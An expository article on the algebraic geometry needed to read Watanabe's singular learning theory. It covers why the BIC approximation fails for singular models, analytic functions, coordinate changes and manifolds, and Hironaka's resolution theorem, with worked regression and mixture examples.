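# The minimal algebraic geometry needed to read Watanabe's singular learning theory

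## The problem Watanabe solves and where geometry enters

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe began at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. It describes how Bayesian learning behaves on large samples when many parameters give the same statistical model, as happens in neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and most other models with layers or hidden variables. Its proofs rely on resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Watanabe's book introduces manifolds and blow-ups early, so a statistician may well conclude that a course in algebraic geometry has to come first. How much of the subject a reader needs to follow the proofs depends on how standard statistical theory fails for these models.

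### The model and the function K

A parametric model is a family of probability densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W of d-dimensional space. A prior φ(w) is a probability density on W that expresses how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. Given independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ from an unknown true distribution q(x), Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the density on W proportional to φ(w) ∏ p(Xᵢ|w). The constant that normalises the posterior is the marginal likelihood,

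Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) ∏ p(Xᵢ|w) dw,

which is the density that model and prior together assign to the whole sample. Statisticians compare models by Zₙ, or by the free energy Fₙ = −log Zₙ. The same quantity governs prediction: the expected loss on a fresh observation after n samples equals the expected rise in free energy from n to n + 1. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, starts from this identity, and much of the theory is a study of how one integral behaves as n grows.

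To study it, let w₀ be an optimal parameter, meaning one that minimises the average of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution. The log density ratio is

f(x,w) = log [ p(x|w₀) / p(x|w) ],

and K(w) is the average of f(x,w) over q. Since w₀ is a minimiser, K is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the optimal parameters. Those parameters make up the zero set. When some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly (the "realisable" case), K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. Watanabe assumes that all optimal parameters give the same density, so that f does not depend on which w₀ one picks; in the realisable case this is automatic.

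Write Kₙ(w) for the average of f(Xᵢ,w) over the sample. Substituting p(x|w) = p(x|w₀) exp(−f(x,w)) gives

Zₙ = ∏ p(Xᵢ|w₀) · ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The product in front does not depend on w, so the integral is the only difficult part. Kₙ approaches K as the sample grows, and for large n only parameters close to the zero set of K contribute much to the integral.

### Where the Gaussian approximation stops working

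Classical statistics evaluates this integral by comparing it with a Gaussian. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, lay out the steps. With high probability the integrand is negligible outside a small neighbourhood of the maximum likelihood estimate. Inside that neighbourhood the log-likelihood is close to a negative definite quadratic form, and a smooth prior is nearly constant. What remains is, up to constants, the integral

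∫ exp(−(n/2) vᵀHv) dv = (2π/n)^(d/2) · (det H)^(−1/2),

where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of K at w₀. In the realisable case H is the Fisher information matrix. Taking logarithms, each parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy, and this is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978.

The formula requires H to be invertible. If H has a zero eigenvalue, the right-hand side is infinite because the quadratic form does not change along the corresponding direction. The higher-order terms that the approximation dropped then determine how fast the integrand decays in that direction. The argument also assumes a single optimum, but this assumption is less essential. If there are finitely many optima, each with an invertible Hessian, each contributes its own Gaussian, and adding them up changes only the constant.

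A regression with two parameters is enough to break it. Let Y = abX + noise, with standard normal noise and E[X²] = 1, and suppose that the true value of ab is 0. Then

f(x,y,a,b) = ½(y − abx)² − ½y² = ½a²b²x² − abxy.

Under the true distribution, Y is noise independent of X, so the last term averages to zero and K(a,b) = ½a²b². The zero set is a cross formed by the lines a = 0 and b = 0. At a point (a,0) on one arm, the Hessian is diagonal with entries 0 and a², so one direction is flat. At the origin, the Hessian is the zero matrix, so the quadratic approximation to K is the constant 0.

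The region of nearly optimal parameters around the cross is also much larger than you would expect from the number of parameters. In a regular model with two parameters, the region where K ≤ ε has area proportional to ε. For K = a²b² on the square [−1,1]², Levine (2026) gives an area of order √ε · log(1/ε) in *Math for AI safety*.

The effect is visible at ordinary sample sizes. Drton and Plummer took a mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, whose three parameters are the mixing weight and the two means. For each sample size n = 50, 60, …, 100, they simulated 200 data sets, computed the ratio of the marginal likelihood to the likelihood of the true density, and plotted the average of twice its logarithm against log n. BIC predicts a slope of −3. When the data came from a genuine mixture of two components, the fitted slope was −2.98. When the data came from a single standard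 normal, it was about −1.62. Singular learning theory predicts −1.5 in that case, and the theoretical line lay inside their confidence bands. The range of sample sizes is narrow, but −3 is clearly wrong for the data from a single normal.

The gap comes from the difference between the two zero sets. A genuine mixture has two optimal parameters, because swapping the component labels gives the same density. These two points are isolated, so they cause no problem. When the true distribution is a single standard normal, the optimal parameters form line segments. Either both means are zero and the weight can take any value, or all the weight is on a component with mean zero and the other mean can take any value.

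### The two obstacles

The sample average Kₙ splits into its expected value and a random part. In the notation used here, Watanabe writes

nKₙ(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · ξₙ(w), where ξₙ(w) = (1/√n) Σ [K(w) − f(Xᵢ,w)] / √K(w).

The function ξₙ is the normalised fluctuation. It has mean zero and converges to a Gaussian process wherever K is positive. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The 2022 review lists two obstacles to using this formula in a singular model.

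One is the volume of the region where K(w) < t, measured by prior probability. The accuracy of Bayesian inference depends on how this volume behaves as t shrinks to zero. In a regular model the region is nearly an ellipsoid, and a textbook formula gives its volume. Near a zero set with crossings or worse singularities, no quadratic form describes the region, and its volume is hard to compute.

The other obstacle is that ξₙ has no definite value on the zero set, where numerator and denominator both vanish and the fraction becomes 0/0. The regression example shows what this means. For a single observation (x,y), the term inside the sum is

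[K − f] / √K = |ab|(1 − x²)/√2 ± √2·xy,

with a plus sign where ab > 0 and a minus sign where ab < 0. Close to the cross the first term disappears and the other does not. The limit is √2·xy from two of the quadrants and −√2·xy from the other two, so no choice of value on the cross makes the function continuous. A regular model has the same ambiguity at its one optimum, but the Gaussian argument never divides by √K and so never runs into it. In a singular model the posterior concentrates along the very set where ξₙ is undefined.

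Dividing by ab instead of |ab| would fix this case. Watanabe treated a harder one in his 1999 conference paper *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*. The model is a small neural network, Y = a·tanh(bX) + c·tanh(dX) + noise, where the true function is zero. Near the origin, K behaves like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)². The limit of the fraction depends on how fast ab + cd goes to zero compared with ab³ + cd³, and the original coordinates offer no obvious single factor to divide by.

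One change of coordinates, w = g(u), removes both obstacles. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that it exists.

### Two meanings of "singular"

The word "singular" has a statistical meaning and a geometric one, and the literature moves between them without much warning.

In the statistical sense, Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, as in the 2022 review, calls the true distribution q regular for the model if there is a unique optimal parameter and the Hessian there is positive definite, and singular otherwise. This property depends on both the true distribution and the model. Other writers apply the term to the model alone. Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information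 matrix is positive definite everywhere, and "strictly singular" if not. Carroll then uses "singular" for both kinds. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) follows the same convention, which reflects that Watanabe's theorems also hold for regular models, as a special case.

In geometry, "singular" describes a point of the zero set where the set is not smooth. However far one zooms in on such a point, no smooth change of coordinates turns the set into a flat piece such as a line or a plane. On the cross, the origin is singular and every other point is smooth.

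A problem can be singular in the statistical sense even when its zero set has no singular point in the geometric sense. For example, let K(a,b) = a² on the plane. The zero set is the line a = 0, which is smooth everywhere, but the optimum is not unique and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and 0, so the problem is statistically singular. Carroll points out that such cases are easy to handle, because b is a free parameter and, after discarding it, the BIC argument works with one parameter instead of two. The regression Y = abX + noise is another example when the true value of ab is 1. Then K = ½(ab − 1)², and the zero set is a hyperbola, which has no singular point, but the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue all along it. The zero set has a singular point only when the true value of ab is 0. It then consists of the two axes, and at the origin, where they cross, there is no free parameter to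 discard.

The calculus test that a level set is smooth wherever the gradient is nonzero cannot distinguish smooth from singular points on the zero set of K. K is never negative, so every zero is a minimum and the gradient vanishes there, in regular and singular models alike. Applied to ab instead of a²b², the test correctly picks out the origin.

Some calculations do depend on which points are smooth. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) uses smooth points of the zero set to obtain upper bounds on the learning coefficient, the number that replaces d/2 in the singular version of BIC. It leaves the geometrically singular points to future work. Watanabe's general proofs do not make this distinction, because the change of coordinates applies at both smooth points and crossings, so a reader does not need to classify singular points to follow them.

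### How resolution came into the proofs

Resolution of singularities played a smaller part in Watanabe's earliest papers than it does now. *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) derives the growth of the free energy, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, from Sato's b-function. This is a polynomial b(z) for which some differential operator turns K^(z+1) into b(z)K^z. The paper uses resolution as an algorithm for computing λ and m. The other 1999 paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, gives the b-function and resolution the same roles. The b-function gives an upper bound on the free energy. For the lower bound, Watanabe bounds the fluctuation with a Taylor expansion and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and neither step needs a resolution.

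These proofs determine the average free energy only up to a bounded error. For the generalisation error, the average divergence from the truth to the Bayesian prediction, the paper proves only that the leading term is λ/n if an asymptotic expansion exists. Watanabe's NIPS 2000 paper, *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, stated Hironaka's theorem in full and proved that λ is at most d/2 when the prior is positive. A long journal article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, followed in 2001.

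Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states the sharper results that the remainder in the free energy converges in distribution and that, unconditionally, n times the average generalisation error tends to λ. For proofs, the note refers to a book Watanabe had published in Japanese that year. Theorems of this kind require the fluctuation itself to have a limit near the zero set, not just a bound on its size, so the 0/0 must be removed.

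The first of the four main formulas in the English book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), is therefore a common standard form for the log likelihood ratio of any singular model. The reviews of 2022 and 2024 give the same argument in a few pages, and the 2024 one is written for physicists. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) still applies the theorem, in this case to a model with Gaussian noise, after checking conditions including that the parameter set is compact, that the prior is smooth and positive, and that the model contains the true distribution.

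## Local tools: analytic functions, coordinates and manifolds

Given a real analytic function, Hironaka's theorem gives an analytic map whose domain is a manifold. To understand the theorem's statement and use the map in an integral, a statistician needs a few undergraduate facts about power series, changes of coordinates and compact sets.

### Analytic functions and flat functions

A real analytic function equals a convergent power series near every point of its domain. Polynomials, exp, sin and tanh are analytic. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, and so are quotients wherever the denominator is nonzero. One series may not cover the whole domain. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is analytic on the real line, but its series at 0 converges only for |x| < 1.

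If an analytic function on a connected domain is not identically zero, then its power series at every point has a nonzero term. The function therefore cannot vanish on a nonempty open set, and its zero set has volume zero.

Smooth (infinitely differentiable) functions can violate both statements. *Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions and some Differentiability Results (2021)* gives the usual example, the function equal to e^(−1/x) for x > 0 and to 0 for x ≤ 0. It is "flat" at 0, meaning that every derivative there is zero, so its Taylor series at 0 is zero although the function is not. It also vanishes on a half-line without vanishing everywhere.

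To see how flatness would affect the theory, let K(x) = exp(−1/x²) for one parameter x in [−1,1], with K(0) = 0. The inequality K(x) ≤ ε holds exactly when |x| ≤ 1/√(log(1/ε)), so the nearly optimal region has length 2/√(log(1/ε)). For K(x) = x^(2k), the length is 2ε^(1/(2k)). At ε = 10⁻¹², the flat function gives 0.38, x⁴ gives 0.002 and x² gives 0.000002. As ε shrinks, the length for the flat function eventually exceeds any fixed positive power of ε, so no monomial K gives the same scaling. The integral of exp(−nK) over [−1,1] then shrinks only like 1/√(log n), which contributes about ½ log log n to the free energy, whereas an analytic K would contribute a multiple of log n.

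A prior that is flat at an optimal parameter, meaning that all its derivatives vanish there, causes a similar failure. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, lets the prior be a positive smooth function times a non-negative analytic one, and requires the second factor to be analytic because of functions like exp(−1/‖w‖²). With that function as the prior and the origin as the only optimal parameter, the errors may no longer scale as 1/n. For example, with one parameter and K(w) = w², the posterior is roughly proportional to exp(−nw² − 1/w²), which peaks at w² = 1/√n, so typical values of K under the posterior are of order 1/√n.

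Blow-ups do not remove flat terms. In one chart of a blow-up, substituting y = xv into F(x,y) = y² + exp(−1/x²) gives x²(v² + x⁻² exp(−1/x²)), where the second term in the bracket is still flat. Kamimoto (2022), in *Resolution of singularities for $C^{\infty}$ functions and meromorphy of local zeta functions*, proves that for smooth functions of two variables that are not flat, blow-ups lead to an "almost" normal crossing form, which is a unit times x^a (y^m + ε₁(x)y^(m−1) + … + ε_m(x)), where every ε_i is flat. If the original function is analytic, the ε_i are zero and an ordinary monomial remains. Nonzero ε_i can give the integral of |f|^s, continued as a function of s, a singularity that is not a pole, and this happens for a family of functions f that includes F. Watanabe obtains the learning coefficient from a pole of this kind of integral.

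The log density ratio f(x,w) depends on the data x as well as on w, so Watanabe needs to define analyticity for it too. He requires f to have power series in w that converge in the L⁶ norm, with coefficients that are functions of x with finite sixth moments. In the regression example, f = ½a²b²x² − abxy is such a series, with coefficient functions ½x² and −xy. Averaging the series over the data term by term gives a power series for K, so K is analytic.

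Mixtures show how this condition can fail. Let the model be a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂ and let the truth be p₂, so that a = 0 is optimal. With r = p₁/p₂,

f(x,a) = −log(1 + a(r(x) − 1)),

whose series in a converges only for |a| < 1/|r(x) − 1|. If r is unbounded, no single interval around 0 works for all x. Watanabe proposes weights α² and β² with α² + β² = 1, which turns the parameter set into a circle. This removes the endpoint a = 0, beyond which the "density" could become negative. It does not cure an unbounded ratio, because the series in α has the same defect, and the ratio of two normal densities with equal variances and different means is unbounded. Normal mixtures therefore need an argument of their own, for which *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities (2023)* refers readers to Section 7.8 of Watanabe's 2009 book.

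### Dividing by a coordinate

If an analytic function F vanishes wherever u₁ = 0, then F = u₁G for some analytic G. To prove this near the origin, write F(u) = Σ c_α u^α, where α runs over lists of d exponents. Setting u₁ = 0 leaves only the terms with α₁ = 0. Their sum is zero for all u₂, …, u_d near the origin, so their coefficients are all zero. Every remaining term contains u₁, so we can factor it out to get G. The series for G converges wherever the original did, since at a point with u₁ ≠ 0 it is the original divided by u₁. For example, e^(ab) − 1 vanishes on both axes, and factoring out a and then b gives ab(1 + ab/2 + a²b²/6 + …).

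If an analytic function F vanishes on u₁ = 0, then u₁ divides F, but higher powers of u₁ may not. For example, u₁ itself vanishes there but is not divisible by u₁². Dividing F by a larger monomial u^k = u₁^(k₁)⋯u_d^(k_d) requires a bound |F(u)| ≤ C|u^k|. If k₁ > 0, the bound implies that F vanishes on u₁ = 0, so F = u₁G for some analytic G. The quotient G satisfies the same bound with k₁ reduced by one, and repeating the argument for each remaining factor shows that u^k divides F. The later proof that u^k divides the log density ratio works the same way, but starts from a bound on an average over x.

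Smooth functions also allow division by u₁, with a smooth quotient, but the process may never stop. Dividing exp(−1/x²) by x any number of times still gives a function that vanishes at 0. If an analytic function of one variable is not identically zero, finitely many divisions by x give a function that is nonzero at 0, so the original function is a power of x times a unit. With two or more variables, the quotient may still vanish somewhere, as in x³ + xy² = x(x² + y²), and this case requires a resolution.

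Division also shows that each factor of a monomial is itself a monomial times a unit. Suppose F₁F₂ = u^c near the origin with c₁ > 0. The product is then zero on the hyperplane u₁ = 0. If neither factor were identically zero there, each would vanish only on a set of zero volume in the hyperplane, and the product could not be zero everywhere on it. So one factor vanishes on the whole hyperplane and is divisible by u₁. Cancelling u₁ from both sides and repeating the argument until no coordinates are left gives two factors whose product is 1, so both are units. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) takes this two-factor case from Watanabe's book and extends it to any number of factors by induction. The lemma lets us resolve K together with the functions that describe the prior and the boundary of W by resolving only their product.

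### Straightening curves

By the analytic inverse function theorem, an analytic map from d-dimensional space to itself has an analytic inverse near any point where its matrix of first derivatives is invertible. The map's components can therefore serve as new coordinates near that point.

The coordinates u = x and v = y − x² turn the parabola y = x² into the line v = 0. The derivative matrix of this change has determinant 1, and the inverse is x = u, y = v + u². The same idea works for the regression example when the true value of ab is 1, where K = ½(ab − 1)². With u = a and v = ab − 1, the determinant is a, which is nonzero on the hyperbola ab = 1. K then becomes ½v², which does not depend on u.

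A change of coordinates can straighten several hypersurfaces at once if they meet transversally, meaning that their defining functions have linearly independent gradients at the common point. Fadinger-Held and Windisch (2026) give a short proof in *Estimation of Calculation Errors and Resolution of Singularities*. Let p₁, …, p_r be the defining functions. Add d − r linear functions, chosen so that all d gradients are independent, and apply the inverse function theorem to the resulting map. In the new coordinates, p_i is the i-th coordinate, and a product p₁^(e₁)⋯p_r^(e_r) is a monomial.

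Their illustration uses two parabolas, y = x² and x = y². The functions y − x² and y² − x have gradients (0,1) and (−1,0) at the origin, so u = y − x² and v = y² − x are valid coordinates there. A function such as K = (y − x²)²(y² − x)² becomes u²v². These coordinates are only local, because the parabolas meet again at (1,1), where u and v are also both zero, so (u,v) does not distinguish the two crossings. Recovering x from u and v means solving the degree-four equation (u + x²)² − x = v, but the theorem guarantees an analytic solution near the origin without requiring an explicit formula.

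The parabolas y = x² and y = −x² do not meet transversally, because both have a horizontal tangent at the origin. An analytic change of coordinates has an invertible derivative, which sends this shared tangent to a single line, so it cannot turn the parabolas into two axes. Three lines through a point of the plane, as in xy(x + y) = 0, cannot become coordinate axes either, because at most two gradients can be linearly independent in the plane, so both cases require blow-ups.

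### Absorbing a unit

After a blow-up, K often has the form a(u)u₁^(2k₁), where a is a unit. Since K is never negative, a is positive and the exponent is even. Define

v₁ = u₁ · a(u)^(1/(2k₁)),

and leave the other coordinates alone. The root of a positive analytic function is analytic. On u₁ = 0 the derivative of v₁ with respect to u₁ is a^(1/(2k₁)), which is positive, so the inverse function theorem accepts v₁, u₂, …, u_d as coordinates. In them K is exactly v₁^(2k₁). If K contains several coordinates, one can put the whole unit into one of them, or spread it over all of them as Jin does. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, refers to two remarks in Watanabe's book for the even exponents and the removal of the unit.

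For example, let K = a² + b² and substitute a = u₁, b = u₁u₂. Then K = u₁²(1 + u₂²), and the substitution multiplies area by |u₁|. Replacing u₁ with v₁ = u₁√(1 + u₂²) turns K into v₁² and the area factor into |v₁|/(1 + u₂²). These are essentially polar coordinates, since v₁ is the signed distance from the origin, u₂ is the slope of the line through the origin and the point, and du₂/(1 + u₂²) is the change in angle.

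The square root is not a rational function, although the substitution before it was a polynomial map. Blow-ups alone, such as those a computer algebra system performs, generally leave a unit in front of the monomial, and removing it requires analytic coordinates. The unit can stay when calculating exponents, because on a small closed region it lies between two positive constants, and replacing it by either one changes only the constant factors in the integral. Watanabe removes it because the exact form makes √K equal to |u^k|, which simplifies the treatment of the fluctuation. The volume factor still has its own unit, as the example shows, and the proofs allow for that.

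### Charts and the projective line

A d-dimensional analytic manifold is a set covered by charts. Each chart labels the points of its region by d coordinates, and where two charts overlap, an analytic map with an analytic inverse converts one set of coordinates into the other. (The formal definition also requires the Hausdorff property, which separates distinct points.) A function on the manifold is analytic if its formula in every chart is analytic.

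Blow-ups depend on the projective line, the manifold of all lines through the origin of the plane. The line through the origin and (x,y) is labeled [x : y], and multiplying both entries by the same nonzero number gives the same line. The natural coordinate is the slope v = y/x, but the vertical line has no slope. A second chart, with coordinate s = x/y, covers every line except the horizontal one, and the vertical line is its ordinary point s = 0. Where both coordinates are defined, s = 1/v, which is analytic because v is nonzero there. Rotating a line by 180 degrees returns it to itself, so the projective line is a closed loop.

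The construction extends to lines through the origin of d-dimensional space. These lines form a manifold of dimension d − 1 with d charts. In the i-th chart, we divide all entries of a point on the line by its i-th entry. For d = 3, the chart with x ≠ 0 has coordinates p = y/x and q = z/x. Changing to the chart with y ≠ 0 sends (p,q) to (1/p, q/p).

The exponents k and h belong to the hypersurface on which K vanishes, so they do not depend on the chart. Suppose one chart describes such a hypersurface by u₁ = 0 and another by v₁ = 0. On the overlap, v₁ vanishes wherever u₁ does, so u₁ divides v₁. For the same reason, v₁ divides u₁. Hence v₁ is u₁ times a unit, and the exponents are the same in both charts. Charts are enough to follow Watanabe, but Larsson attaches one pair of exponents to each hypersurface and observes that the literature on singular learning theory tends to work only in charts.

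### From a compact set to finitely many cubes

Two assumptions let us add up contributions from finitely many charts, even if the whole manifold needs infinitely many. The parameter set W is compact, which in d-dimensional space means closed and bounded, and the resolution map g is proper, which means that the inverse image of a compact set is compact. Hence g⁻¹(W) is compact. Each of its points has a chart around it in which K and the volume factor have normal crossing form, and by compactness finitely many of these charts cover g⁻¹(W). So λ is the minimum of a finite list of positive fractions, which means that it is positive and some chart attains it.

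Properness also rules out removing singularities by deleting them. Deleting the origin from the plane turns the cross ab = 0 into four separate smooth pieces, but the inclusion of the punctured plane into the plane is not proper, because the inverse image of a closed disc around the origin is a disc with a missing point. A single chart of a blow-up is not proper either. Under (u,v) ↦ (u,uv), the inverse image of the square [−1,1]² contains every point (0,v), so it is unbounded. Adding the second chart fixes this because it covers the steep directions with the bounded range |s| ≤ 1.

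Compactness of W is a real restriction on the model. Watanabe's example is regression with the function a·sin(bx), where the true function is zero and b is unbounded. With b large enough, the curve can pass arbitrarily close to every data point, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. He explains that infinity acts as a singularity here even though f is analytic at every finite parameter.

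It remains to split an integral over W among overlapping charts without counting any region twice. A partition of unity does this. It is a family of smooth non-negative functions ρ_α, one for each chart, such that ρ_α is zero outside its chart and the functions add up to 1 at every point. Suppose two charts cover the interval (−2,2), one being (−2,1.5) and the other (−1.5,2). Let e(t) equal e^(−1/t) for t > 0 and 0 otherwise, and set

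ρ₁(x) = e(1 − x) / [e(1 − x) + e(1 + x)], ρ₂ = 1 − ρ₁.

Then ρ₁ is 1 for x ≤ −1, falls smoothly, and is 0 for x ≥ 1. No analytic function could do this, since it would be zero on an open set. The weights are usually built from flat functions, which are not allowed in K.

Since g is one-to-one outside a set of volume zero, the change of variables formula gives

∫_W exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = Σ_α ∫ ρ_α(u) exp(−nK(g(u))) φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| du,

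with finitely many terms, where each integral runs over the part of its chart that g maps into W. To standardise these domains, choose each chart as a box centred at a point and cut it along the coordinate hyperplanes into 2^d pieces. Reversing the signs of coordinates where necessary turns each piece into [0,b]^d. There every coordinate is non-negative, so |u^h| is u^h and √K is u^k. The cutting also takes care of the boundary of W. If π(w) ≥ 0 is one of the inequalities that define W, the lemma on factors makes π(g(u)) a unit times a monomial, which has a constant sign inside each piece. As Jin shows, each piece then either lies entirely inside the region of integration or meets it in a set of volume zero.

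Watanabe takes the cubes to be [0,1]^d "without loss of generality" and writes each term as

∫ exp(−nu^(2k)) u^h ψ(u) du,

where k, h and the positive smooth function ψ depend on the chart. Two details are hidden in this. Stretching [0,b] to [0,1] puts a constant in front of u^(2k), which has the same effect as multiplying n by that constant and so leaves the power of n unchanged. And ρ_α falls to zero at the edge of its chart, so a ψ that includes it is not positive everywhere. Jin's bounds avoid the weights altogether. The integral is at most the sum over all the cubes, because overlaps only add to the sum, and at least the contribution of any single cube that g maps into the region. With finitely many cubes these two bounds differ by a constant factor, which is enough to find λ and m.

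## Hironaka's theorem, clause by clause

The sum over cubes in the previous section assumes that a resolution map g exists. Hironaka's theorem guarantees this, and the statement below is close to the one in Watanabe's 2024 review.

Let K ≥ 0 be a real analytic function on a connected open set that contains the compact parameter set W. Suppose that K is zero somewhere in W but not everywhere, and let φ be the prior. Then there are a d-dimensional analytic manifold M and a proper analytic map g from M to the parameter space such that every point of M with K(g(u)) = 0 is the origin of a chart in which

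K(g(u)) = u^(2k) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u^h| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

The exponents are non-negative integers, at least one k_j is positive, and b is a positive analytic function. The map g is one-to-one away from the zero set of K.

Watanabe's reviews omit the condition that K is not identically zero. If K were identically zero, every parameter would be optimal, the posterior would equal the prior, and there would be no exponents to find. The charts here are centred only at zeros of K. This is enough because where K ≥ ε > 0, the factor exp(−nK) is at most exp(−nε), which is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n for large n.

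### K becomes a monomial

The formula for K removes both obstacles that stopped the classical argument. On a cube, exp(−nK) becomes exp(−nu^(2k)), and the decay of its integral follows from one-variable integrals. The formula also gives √K = |u^k|, so the denominator of the fluctuation ξₙ is a monomial, which can be cancelled by dividing by coordinates.

The exponents depend on the chart. For K = ½a²b², a chart at the origin has k = (1,1) after we rescale a coordinate to absorb the ½. Near (0,1), on one arm of the cross, we can replace the coordinate a with ab/√2. K is the square of this new coordinate, so k = (1,0).

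Even a regular model shows why the map g has to be analytic. Let the data be pairs (y₁,y₂) of independent normal variables with unit variance and means a and b, and let the true means be zero. Then K = ½(a² + b²) and f = K − (ay₁ + by₂). In polar coordinates a = u cos v, b = u sin v, the ratio f/u tends to −(y₁ cos v + y₂ sin v) as u → 0. If we twist the coordinates by replacing the angle v with v + log u, K is still ½u², the area factor is still u, and the map is still one-to-one for u > 0. But f/u now contains cos(v + log u), which oscillates as u → 0 and has no limit. The twisted map would still work for calculating λ, which needs only K and the volume factor, but not for proving that the fluctuation has a limit.

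### The volume factor becomes a monomial too

One might expect |g′| to take care of itself once K is a monomial, but it need not. Take K(w) = w₁² and

g(u₁,u₂) = (u₁, u₁²u₂ + u₂³/3).

This map is analytic, proper and one-to-one, and K(g(u)) = u₁². Its Jacobian determinant is u₁² + u₂², which vanishes only at the origin and so is not a unit times a monomial there. The exponents h therefore don't exist at the origin, even though the original coordinates were fine. Hironaka's theorem guarantees a map whose Jacobian determinant is a unit times a monomial in suitable local coordinates around each point.

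### One-to-one and proper

Because g is one-to-one outside a set of volume zero, the change of variables counts no part of W twice, and Watanabe can treat the model p(x|g(u)) with prior φ(g(u))|g′(u)| on M as equivalent to the original model and prior on W. Polar coordinates with u running over all real numbers and v over a full circle lack this property, because (u,v) and (−u,v+π) give the same point. That double count is uniform, so it only multiplies the integral by 2. If g covered one region three times and another once, it would distort the posterior, though λ and m would not change.

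On the zero set, g is usually far from one-to-one. For example, a blow-up of the plane at a point sends a whole projective line to that point.

Properness limits the sum to finitely many charts, as the previous section explained. It also ensures that every optimal parameter in the interior of W has a preimage in M. Let w₀ be such a parameter. Since K is not identically zero, some sequence of points with K(w) > 0 converges to w₀, and each point has a preimage in M. By properness, these preimages lie in a compact set, so a subsequence of them converges to some u, and g(u) = w₀ by continuity.

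### Why the prior has to go in with K

Suppose that K = a²b² on the square [−1,1]². K is already a monomial, so with a uniform prior the identity map will do, and k = (1,1) and h = (0,0) give λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Now let the prior be φ = ⅜(a − b)², which vanishes on the diagonal. The zeros of K and φ together form three lines through the origin, and no analytic coordinates can turn three lines in the plane into axes. A blow-up of the origin, a = u and b = uv, gives

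K = u⁴v², φ|g′| = ⅜|u|³(1 − v)².

At u = v = 0 the exponents are k = (2,1) and h = (3,0). The ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) is 1 for u and 1/2 for v, so only one coordinate attains the minimum. In the other charts, no ratio is below 1/2 and at most one coordinate has ratio 1/2. So λ is still 1/2, but m drops to 1, and the log log n term disappears from the free energy. Resolving K without the prior would give the wrong m.

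Priors that vanish at optimal parameters occur in practice. Jeffreys' prior, proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, is zero at the singular parameters of neural networks and normal mixtures. Watanabe's NIPS 2000 paper proves that under this prior either λ > d/2, or λ = d/2 and m = 1. The version of Hironaka's theorem in that paper covers K, with a positive factor in front of the monomial, but not the prior or the Jacobian.

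The simultaneous version of the theorem treats several functions at once. If f₀, …, f_r are analytic functions, none identically zero, then a single proper analytic map g puts all of them into normal crossing form. In each chart, f₀(g(u)) is a monomial up to sign, while the other f_i(g(u)) and the Jacobian determinant are monomials times units. This follows from applying the ordinary theorem to the product f₀f₁⋯f_r and using the lemma that every factor of a monomial is a monomial times a unit. The map is then one-to-one only away from the zeros of the product, but these zeros still have volume zero.

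In general, a change of coordinates can remove the unit from only one of the functions. For example, u² and u²(1 + u) cannot both become exact monomials, because their ratio, 1 + u, is not constant in any coordinates. If K is made an exact monomial, the volume factor therefore generally keeps its unit b.

If the prior is a positive smooth function times a non-negative analytic one, the analytic factor goes into the list of functions and the positive factor goes into b, which is then smooth rather than analytic. Watanabe's 2024 review instead assumes that φ is smooth and supported in the interior of W. Read literally, the formula for the volume factor then fails near the edge of W, where φ is zero on an open set but b(u)|u^h| is not. The formula still holds wherever φ is positive, which is enough for λ and m provided that some optimal parameter with positive prior density attains them.

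### Parameter sets with a boundary

If the prior's support lies in the interior of W, the integrand vanishes before it reaches the boundary, so the boundary doesn't affect the integral. This assumption excludes important cases, such as a mixture in which the optimal weight of one component is zero. *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (Lin, 2011) extends the standard asymptotic theory to compact semianalytic parameter sets, which are defined by analytic equations and inequalities. The extension requires no new geometry, because the division into boxes from the previous section still applies once the functions that define W are included among those resolved simultaneously.

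A boundary can change the answer considerably. Let K = a² + b² with a uniform prior on the region

0 ≤ a ≤ 1, −a² ≤ b ≤ a²,

which narrows to a cusp at the optimal parameter (0,0). Two blow-ups in succession give the substitution a = u, b = u²v. The boundary functions a² − b and a² + b become u²(1 − v) and u²(1 + v), so the region turns into the rectangle 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, −1 ≤ v ≤ 1. K becomes u²(1 + u²v²) and the volume factor is u², so λ = (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. On a full square around the origin the same K has λ = 1. The bound λ ≤ d/2 for positive priors therefore needs an optimal parameter in the interior of W, which the NIPS 2000 paper assumes.

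### What the theorem leaves open

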